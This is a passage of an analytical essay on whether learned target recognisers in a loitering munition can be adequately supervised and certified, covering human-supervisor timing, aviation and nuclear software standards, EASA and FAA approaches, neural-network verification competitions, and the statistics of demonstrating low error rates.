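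The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that unambiguous ethical guidelines are necessary, though it does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine, whose new chapter is about the future.

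The change would alter what happens when an operator misses a deadline. If a human must initiate the attack, a distracted or overloaded operator delays it, but if the AI initiates it and a human monitors, the same lapse lets it go ahead. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington that September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Under the doctrine, as Bloomberg described it, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", which would leave monitors less time unless someone sets a minimum.

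### Can training and better displays solve the problem?

Supporters of supervised weapons can reply that all this is an argument for better training and equipment. The evidence partly supports them. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. The Army changed its Patriot courses to include incidents like those of 2003, taught operators to question the computer's classifications and added oversight to the chain of command. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, through new software, displays and training.

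Better preparation could also make a real difference to the munition's supervisor. Suppose practice and a clearer picture cut the assessment from 10 seconds to 5 and the decision from 5 to 3. The total falls to 13 seconds, which leaves a margin of 7 seconds with one munition, enough to recover from a 5-second mistake. With ten munitions, a nomination arrives every 12 seconds, so the margin shrinks by a second each time and the ninth abort is late. If several nominations arrived together, the first late abort would come sooner.

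A display could put the most doubtful nominations first, but only if the software could identify them. If it used the recogniser's scores, a tractor with a score of 0.95 would go to the bottom of the list. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that an operator may also react differently to the same estimate depending on whether it is worded as a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile or a 5 per cent probability that it is not. She doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful control, especially over a swarm, and would look for more of it in design and planning.

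Long quiet periods may be harder for supervisors than busy ones. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant under those conditions. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a supervisor is most needed. He reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen its Patriot training after 2003 and that crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening when tests of new software departed from the script.

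An optimist could fairly answer that the Army never properly tried the reforms. Hawley himself thinks highly automated air defence is necessary against a mass missile attack, where operators who checked everything would be overwhelmed. But he wants expert crews who have learned from experience when to trust the system. If a weapon's safety depends on such crews, it should be approved only when there is evidence that they exist.

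No armed force appears to have published a validation of weapon supervisors comparable to those in nuclear power, which use representative crews, realistic scenarios and pass marks fixed in advance. Classified trials may exist, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. The public record suggests that Patriot crews were not tested to this standard. Hawley found that the Army's testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires. In a later trial of upgraded software, the crews had not reached their training objectives, and friendly shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

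A proper trial would be easier to run for the munition than for a reactor, because each decision takes seconds instead of hours. Supervisors would have to stop about 300 false nominations in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. If one nomination in 20 were false, the trial would need 6,000 nominations, or about 33 hours of work at 20 seconds each, which a dozen supervisors could share in an afternoon. But false nominations that frequent would keep the supervisors alert. At a rate of one in 1,000, the trial would take nearly 1,700 hours.

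## Specifications, and what is missing when behaviour is learned

If nobody can count on the supervisor to stop wrong attacks, safety depends more on how rarely the recogniser nominates the wrong object. For ordinary safety software, a regulator wants evidence that the program matches a written specification. A target recogniser has no complete specification to match, and civil regulators are still deciding what other evidence to accept.

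### From requirement to code

The munition also contains ordinary software, such as the function that enforces the 30-minute limit. In a civil aircraft, engineers would verify a function like this under DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Its five levels follow the severity classes. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, level B a hazardous one, level C a major one, and level D a minor one, while level E is for software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

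Engineers start with a system requirement, in this case that the munition must not begin an attack more than 30 minutes after launch. They derive a high-level software requirement from it: the software must block the dive command if more than 1,800 seconds have passed since launch or if the clock signal is invalid. A low-level requirement then gives a programmer everything needed to write the code, which takes a few lines. It might read: "Ten times a second, subtract the launch time from the current time. If the result is greater than 1,800, or the clock's validity flag is 0, set BLOCK to 1."

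Reviewers check each step against the one above it, and engineers record links in both directions. They can follow the links down to confirm that some piece of code implements each requirement, and up to confirm that every piece of code serves a requirement. If a line blocked the dive on Sundays but linked to no requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the line should not be there.

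Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would repeat any mistake in it. For the time limit, they would try 1,799, 1,800 and 1,801 seconds, then a clock that stops or runs backwards. Certification covers equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data as well as normal operation, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

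While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, known as structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the munition attacks only if the score is above 0.8, the target is inside the square and time has not run out. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A: one in which all three hold, and three in which exactly one does not. If the programmer had typed "or" in place of an "and", at least one of those tests would fail. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs.

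Level A also requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, which means that someone other than the author does the checking.

### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

None of this work produces a figure for how often the software will fail. Under DO-178C, engineers may not use a software level as a failure rate in a safety assessment. Maintenance records show how often a pump wears out, but a software error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The standard limits such errors by controlling how people write and check the program, partly because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

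IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, appears to offer a figure. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure rates. The band depends on whether the safety function is needed rarely, as with an emergency shutdown, or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
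|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Engineers calculate the hardware's contribution to the failure rate from data on how often its parts fail. They make no such calculation for design errors in new software. Instead, the SIL determines which development techniques they should use, with stricter ones at higher levels. Calling a program "SIL 3" therefore describes how its developers worked, not a measured failure rate of one in 10 million hours. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but this is not a general ban on learned components.

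The nuclear counterpart is IEC 60880, which covers software for the functions most important to safety, such as automatic reactor shutdown. It also relies on a controlled process, with a verification team separate from the designers, and it favours simple programs with predictable timing. Nuclear engineers are particularly concerned with errors that every copy of a program shares. A reactor may have four protection channels, but if all four run the same faulty code, they can all fail at once. Similarly, if one of ten munitions with identical weights misclassifies a certain model of tractor as a tank, the other nine will too.

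Regulators approve ordinary software without knowing its failure rate. Their confidence comes from people reading each step and judging whether it follows from the step above. The record suggests that this works, since airliner accidents involving software, including the two 737 MAX crashes, have mostly come from wrong requirements rather than code that departed from them. A reviewer cannot make that judgement about a learned recogniser, which consists of millions of numbers, so it is fair to demand a failure rate for the recogniser even though regulators do not require one for ordinary software.

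### Where "attack only armoured vehicles" gets stuck

The same steps can be tried on the munition's most important requirement.

| Step | No attack after 30 minutes | Attack only armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Block the dive after 1,800 seconds or if the clock is invalid | At least 95 in 100 armoured vehicles, and at most 1 in 10,000 other objects, may score above 0.8 |
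| Low-level requirement | Subtract, compare, set BLOCK | Nobody can write one |
| Code | A few lines that do exactly this | General arithmetic that would run equally well with weights for recognising cats |
| Tests | Times just below, at and above the limit | Sample pictures, with no known boundary to test around |
| Full structural coverage | The tests have exercised every line and condition | One picture is enough |

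The high-level requirement can be written, though the figures here are invented. Unlike the time limit, it allows some errors, and somebody has to choose how many. Even if the munition wrongly nominates only one in 10,000 civilian vehicles, when it scores 1,000 of them and one tank it will nominate on average 0.1 civilian vehicles and 0.95 tanks, so roughly one nomination in ten will be wrong.

The method fails at the next step down, writing the low-level requirements. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and a low-level requirement would have to define which combinations of them show an armoured vehicle. Requiring tracks, a turret and a gun would not solve the problem, because some armoured vehicles have wheels, some harvesters have tracks, and someone would still have to define a track in pixels. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a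 presentation by the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, states that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details to the functions the aircraft needs.

Structural coverage also stops being informative. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. An untrained recogniser with random weights would get the same result. The four level A tests described earlier would confirm that the munition attacks at a score of 0.81 and does not attack at 0.79, but they would not show whether the recogniser gives a tractor a score of 0.81.

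Part of the recogniser is still ordinary software. Engineers can verify that its computer multiplies and adds correctly. They can also check whether a model trained on powerful machines behaves slightly differently on a small onboard computer, a problem that Bezzecchi and colleagues raise. For instance, a tractor's score could move from 0.79 to 0.81 if developers round the weights to save memory.

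Without a written specification, the training data act as an implicit one. If labellers are instructed to mark "anything with tracks" as an armoured vehicle, the recogniser will learn to classify excavators as armoured vehicles, and the weapon could attack them. A reviewer would quickly spot that mistake in a written requirement, but would find it in 100,000 labelled pictures only by coming across a mislabelled excavator.

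Omissions are also harder to find. Developers can list the conditions the weapon should handle and count the pictures for each. Four seasons, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, ten vehicle types and four degrees of concealment make 1,440 combinations, so 100,000 pictures would give about 69 for each if spread evenly. By counting, developers would find that they had no pictures of a certain tank in winter fog, but they could still miss a condition they had left off the list, such as smoke from burning fields.

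### Unwritable, unmet and wrong requirements

People who call learned weapons unverifiable may have any of three problems in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

Nobody can write a requirement that defines a tank in terms of pixels. Collecting more pictures may improve the recogniser but does not produce that definition. Without it, reviewers lose their usual way of finding other mistakes before a test or an accident exposes them.

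A system can also fail to meet a clear requirement, as when the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the recogniser nominates 1 in 500 snow-covered tractors. Tests with enough pictures of tractors in snow would reveal this failure, and retraining might fix it. It is harder to determine how much tests or formal proof can establish in general.

Finally, the requirement itself may be wrong. A recogniser that perfectly met a requirement to find armoured vehicles would nominate an armoured ambulance marked with a red cross, a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands, and an old tank on a plinth in a village square. The 737 MAX's MCAS software also had a defect in its requirements. Better recognition would not correct this kind of defect, and could lead the system to nominate more ambulances.

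Validation is meant to catch such errors. An army lawyer who read "attack only armoured vehicles" would probably ask about ambulances, and the developers could then add an exception for marked ambulances and surrendering crews. But the munition would have to recognise a mud-covered red cross and a gesture of surrender from several hundred metres up, and nobody can write pixel-level requirements for those either.

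### EASA's learning assurance

The UK Civil Aviation Authority considered the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning (*UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*). EASA, which had already reached a similar view, keeps written requirements for the whole system but accepts that the parts that rely on learning need different methods.

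EASA's main proposal, developed in a March 2024 concept paper, is learning assurance: planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle unseen data, and remain robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's version is a W. The first V ends with a trained model that developers have checked on independent data. The second puts that model on the aircraft's own computer and checks it again as part of the complete system. Applied to the munition, the evidence would include:

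1. A definition of the operating domain, covering such things as seasons, altitudes, cameras and vehicle types.
2. Evidence that the data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain, with separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. Records that link each version of the recogniser to the data and settings that produced it.
4. Results on independent pictures, a limit on how much worse the recogniser could do on new ones, and tests with noise and other small changes.
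5. Evidence that the move to the onboard computer did not degrade it.
6. Explanations suited to engineers and to users, and recordings that allow investigators to reconstruct an accident.

Much of this addresses systems that fail to meet their requirements, and the work on data partly replaces requirements that nobody can write. People who understand the task must still deal with requirements that are wrong. EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough, in which case other measures must deal with the remaining risk.

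*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA funded the MLEAP research project on three of the hardest topics: whether data are representative, what can be guaranteed about a model's performance on new data, and robustness. The project's findings feed into the rules EASA is now writing.

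Under the 2024 paper, EASA for now accepts no learned components at levels A or B. It accepts components that learned from unlabelled data only at level D, and it has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for later. Its reasons include limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the most demanding objectives.

These limits would rule out the munition's recogniser if it were a civil product. Under aviation's severity classes, a mistaken attack that killed a tractor driver would probably count as hazardous (level B), and one that killed many children on a school bus would count as catastrophic (level A).

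EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At level 1 they assist a person, and at level 2 they work with a person who keeps full oversight. At level 3 they make and carry out decisions themselves, either with a human safeguard (3A) or without supervision (3B). The munition would be at 3A while its video link worked and at 3B once jamming cut the link. The 2024 guidance stops at level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft that also covers level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

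Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not replied to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

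EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the first proposal would initially limit criticality and forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. That process would be awkward for the Ukrainian developers who retrain quickly to keep up with new camouflage. They would have to assess what had changed with each new set of weights and gather fresh evidence where the change mattered, and the enemy might change the camouflage again before they finished.

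### The unfinished industry standard

EASA hopes to draw on a standard that industry and regulators are writing together, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and began with a gap analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, as that analysis is titled, explains why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

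The standard's first issue is to cover the whole development of a learned component, including its requirements, data, training and verification, and its integration into ordinary software and hardware. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed in service. The highest level it allows is C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis leads to level A or B.

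It also leaves out human factors and information security, which separate groups are working on. Airliner developers can use existing standards for much of this. For the munition, human factors concern the supervisor, and information security concerns an enemy who deliberately interferes with the weapon.

The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples are due in mid-2027.

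In the draft, the committee treats safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds and how much error is acceptable. A tractor with a score of 0.81 therefore need not be a fault in the recogniser, because the requirement allowed for a certain number of such errors. Whoever set that number made a decision about tractor drivers' lives, which nobody would have had to state so openly under a conventional requirement such as "shall not attack civilian vehicles".

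### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles but no detailed rules. The agency wants to use existing methods wherever they work, begin with less critical functions and settle new problems one project at a time. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and plans to approve learned systems first.

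Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also worries that the draft industry standard focuses on how developers work and not enough on the resulting model. The FAA would prefer applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished system and show that the system meets them. These properties include its expected error, how confident one can be in its output, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, how it behaves outside its operating domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the munition, an applicant might have to show how much a tractor's score changes as the sun gets lower.

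I think the FAA's worry is justified, because a team can keep excellent records while training a poor recogniser. But good measurements can also mislead if nobody examines where the data came from. If the test pictures show the same tanks on the same afternoon as the training pictures, the recogniser will look much better than it is. An authority would need both records of how the recogniser was developed, including where its data came from, and measurements of its performance.

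Some engineers see less need for new methods. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, an industry representative, argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique they used to build it. By contrast, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's article that it considers systems unsuitable for safety roles if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions.

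Ford's example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how the company would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning.

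It does show that, but for an unusually convenient case. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers can in principle work out the right altitude for any flight and compare it with the network's output. The old calculation is in effect the specification. Developers of a target recogniser train a model because they have no conventional program that always identifies a tank correctly, so they have nothing equivalent to check the model against.

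### What regulators have approved so far

The dates forecast for the first European approvals have passed. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped its camera-based system for spotting other aircraft would be certified by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that a system that warns of runway overruns would probably be first, followed by traffic detection.

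In September, EASA (2026) described its work on AI to Asian and Pacific regulators, listing guidance, research and consultations but no approved product. Such an overview might omit one, but all the candidates support a pilot who makes the decision. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved a learned component for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

Research has not yet settled how to certify systems whose behaviour is learned. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report, describes uncertainty about how to do so confidently, although the work behind it ended in September 2024.

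### Guidance for industry in general and for nuclear power

Outside aviation, the closest thing to a general framework is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI from January 2024. It contains guidance but no requirements. It classifies AI by how well engineers can assure it and by how it is used, from making automatic decisions within a safety function to being separated so that it cannot affect safety.

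The report defines three classes for assurance. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods to show the necessary properties, and engineers can identify them. Nobody knows of adequate methods for class III. The munition's recogniser makes automatic decisions, and its developers would have to argue that it belongs in class II. The report does not exclude particular SILs or kinds of learning. A planned three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements, with further advice and worked examples. Regulators and certification bodies, rather than either document, approve products.

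In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They want developers to apply established safety engineering, consider the people who will use the system, manage the AI throughout its life and document the case for its safety. Scrutiny should increase with the AI's autonomy and with the consequences of its failure. The regulators set no cut-off by safety category and exclude no kind of learning, but they recognise that an AI component's failure probability is difficult to estimate. They therefore recommend designing the rest of the system to cope if the AI fails.

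*Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is more detailed. It deals separately with tolerating an AI's failures, supervising it automatically and supervising it with people. It also covers properties of the component itself, such as indeterminate behaviour and overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of the general pattern). No nuclear regulator appears to have approved a learned component for a function as critical as reactor shutdown.

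A reactor designer can fairly easily follow the advice to plan for the AI's failure. If a learned program's forecast of pump wear is wrong, a conventional protection system still shuts the reactor down when the coolant flow drops. The munition's conventional functions can keep it inside its square and stop it after 30 minutes, but none of them can detect whether the object in front of it is a tank.

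## What proof and testing can show about a target recogniser

Since the munition's conventional functions cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, its developers need evidence about the recogniser itself. They can try to prove mathematically that it behaves a certain way for every picture in some set (formal verification), or they can test it on many pictures and count its mistakes.

### What a proof about a network states

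Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular picture do not change the answer. Take a photograph of a tractor that the recogniser scores at 0.3. Call the list of its 921,600 pixel values *x*₀ and the recogniser's score *s*. With an attack threshold of 0.8, the recogniser is locally robust at *x*₀ if

*s*(*x*) ≤ 0.8 for every picture *x* in which no number differs from its counterpart in *x*₀ by more than ε

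A common choice for ε is 1/255, the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary digital picture records. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3 to the power of 921,600 possible pictures, a number about 440,000 digits long. Nobody can try them all, so a solver works with whole ranges of numbers at once and searches for a counterexample, a picture within the limits that scores above 0.8. If the solver rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property.

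The search is hard because of the units that make up most networks. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A tiny network might take an input *x* between −1 and 1, feed *x* to one ReLU and −*x* to another, and add their outputs. The claim to prove is that this sum never exceeds 1.

Each ReLU's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the output is at most 2. That estimate is too loose because the two ReLUs can never both be positive. The solver therefore splits the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first gives 0 and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. If *x* is 0, the output is 0, so the claim holds in all three cases.

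Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. The paper's solver avoided most of the splitting. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by allowing temporary violations of the ReLU rule during the search. It then corrected these one at a time and split a ReLU into two cases only when necessary.

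### Why the method suited ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The output is advice either to turn or to carry on ("clear of conflict"). The solver proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

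An aviation engineer could have written those properties as requirements before anyone trained a network. "Far away" is a range of values for one input, and the solver can check the whole range, including encounters that no tester thought of.

The munition's camera supplies no input of that kind. No single pixel stands for distance or for "tractor", and since nobody can define a tractor in pixels, a solver has no set of all tractor pictures to check. Developers can instead prove that the recogniser is robust to tiny changes in pictures that people have already labelled. But if the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, many of the values along the tractor's edges change by far more than 1/255. The proof also doesn't cover the same tractor at dusk. And if the recogniser wrongly scores a tractor at 0.9, proving robustness there would only show that it makes the same mistake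 on nearly identical pictures.

Some researchers get round this by connecting the recogniser to an image generator, a second network that turns a few meaningful numbers into a picture. One set of test problems uses a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One of its five inputs sets the distance to that vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. A solver can treat the two networks as one and prove properties over small ranges of the five inputs. For the munition, developers could at least state a property such as "no tractor between 200 and 400 metres away scores above 0.8". A proof of this would hold for every such picture the generator can draw, but it would not cover a tractor with a raised front loader, which looks a little like a gun from some angles, if the generator never draws one.

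### What solvers could do in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the solvers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven solvers did on 25 sets of problems. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of about two minutes for each, whereas in 2017 some cases had taken days and others had never finished. The table gives results for the overall winner, a solver from the University of Illinois and its partners.

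| Problem set | Numbers in each input | Weights in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 proved and 47 disproved, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 3,072 | About 70,000 | 125 proved, of 200 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 proved and 29 disproved, of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to about 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | None proved and 43 disproved, of 45 |
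| Full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 17 proved and 1 disproved, of 18 |

The sets with 3,072 inputs left out the easiest cases, so their results understate the solver's ability. The solver settled all 18 cases on the largest network, so size alone is not the obstacle, although in some of those cases only a single pixel could change.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest to a target recogniser. They store most of their weights as +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap chips, which drone makers also favour. Two of the three classify more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet in almost every case the solver found pixel changes that made the network misclassify the sign. Nine of the 45 cases allowed each pixel value to change by only one step. The networks failed at least seven of these, since only two of the 45 cases were left unresolved. These failures do not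 show that the networks often misread signs on the road, because the solver finds the worst possible pattern of changes, which a camera would almost never produce by chance.

Another set of problems covers camera movement, which matters more to a munition than changes to individual pixels. The winning tool settled 99 of 100 cases, proving 94 and disproving five. The movements were only around a quarter of a thousandth of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a munition flying at 30 metres a second covers in a third of a microsecond.

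Solvers also contain errors. In one set of 50 false properties, one solver reported proofs of 12 and another reported proofs of 18. In other cases, a counterexample fooled a network on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof from the developer's machine might therefore not hold on the munition's chip. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

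The tools are getting faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a dozen vision-transformer cases for which only one tool returned an answer, each time in under two seconds. Such answers deserve some caution because there is no second tool to confirm them. In 2025 the tool NNV, which can use a statistical method on large networks, reported 190 proofs for the 200 small photographs. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, 19 of those proofs turned out to be wrong.

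### How many clean trials a failure rate needs

Testing does not require anyone to define a tractor in pixels. The testers show the recogniser *n* civilian vehicles and count how many it wrongly nominates. If it would wrongly nominate a share *p* of all such vehicles, the chance that it gets all *n* right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials to make a lucky clean run no more than 5 per cent likely:

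(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the condition becomes

*n* ≥ 3/*p*, or equivalently *p* ≤ 3/*n*

To show that the recogniser wrongly nominates fewer than one civilian vehicle in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. To allow for one mistake, they must plan about 47,000 trials from the start.

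The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers film 300 tractors and take 100 frames of each, giving 30,000 pictures. A recogniser that gets one frame of a tractor right will probably get the next one right too. In the worst case the testers have only 300 trials, and can claim an error rate below one in 100. This is another reason we can learn so little from the number of frames in a developer's collection.

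The developers also cannot keep retraining until a version passes and then ignore the earlier attempts. A recogniser whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the developers test 14 versions with that rate, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

The trials must also be representative, meaning the testers draw the vehicles, backgrounds, light and viewing angles from the conditions the weapon will meet. The calculation cannot check this, which is why a lot of effort in EASA's learning assurance goes into it.

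### From an error rate to wrong attacks

How low the rate needs to be depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each tank. Suppose the munition's square contains 200 civilian vehicles and 5 tanks, and an army sends enough munitions to attack everything their recognisers nominate. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly nominates 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On average:

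- wrong engagements: 0.01 × 200 = 2
- correct engagements: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- share of engagements that are wrong: 2 ÷ 6.75, or about 30 per cent

If a recogniser correctly classifies 99 per cent of civilian vehicles, almost a third of the resulting attacks can still be false engagements. Detecting every tank would only lower that share to 29 per cent. Reducing the rate at which the recogniser wrongly nominates civilian vehicles as targets would lower it far more.

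| Civilian vehicles wrongly nominated | Clean trials needed to show it | Wrong attacks among 200 vehicles | Share wrong with 5 tanks | Share wrong with 1 tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 | 30% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.02 | 0.4% | 2% |

If the scout was mistaken and the square contains no tanks at all, every engagement is wrong, however good the recogniser.

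The rates here are per vehicle, but developers often measure them per picture. A munition that circles for half an hour may score the same tractor dozens of times, and a single score above the threshold is enough to trigger an attack. If each picture carried an independent 1 in 100 chance of error, 30 pictures would give a 26 per cent chance of attacking the tractor. The errors are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but testers need to run whole flights to find it.

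### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion

Testers could photograph 30,000 different civilian vehicles, though the work would be tedious. If the recogniser made no mistakes on them, the test would support an error rate of at most one in 10,000, which might still not satisfy a regulator. If an army's munitions assessed two million civilian vehicles during a campaign, that rate would mean 200 wrong attacks. Reducing that to two would require a rate of one in a million, and testers would have to show the recogniser three million vehicles without a mistake.

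Aviation faced this problem long before machine learning. By the same calculation, showing a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would require three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years to complete that testing.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid the excessive testing needed to demonstrate the very low failure rates required of such software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix errors, did not reduce the testing enough. They also rejected the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, because nobody could confirm it by experiment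 at such low failure rates.

The last objection applies to a weapon with two recognisers that must agree before it attacks. If each mistakes one tractor in 100 for a target and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one tractor in 10,000. But if half of the tractors that fool one recogniser also fool the other, perhaps because both learned from pictures of muddy tanks, both will be wrong about one in 200.

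Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a clean record is all that someone knows about a system, the chance that it will run for as long again without a failure is only about even. After 30,000 tractors without a mistake, there is roughly a 50 per cent chance of at least one mistake among the next 30,000. They argued that the most critical software often needed to be more reliable than anyone could demonstrate, even if it was in fact that reliable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

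Industrial standards have not resolved this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its top safety level, even though, according to another part of the same standard, very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The difficulty is worse for a recogniser because nobody can review its design step by step.

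### New terrain and new angles

The best public measurements of how well recognisers work when conditions change come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes as an aircraft flies past. For more than 25 years the standard test was MSTAR, a set of American radar pictures of ten military vehicles. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on it.

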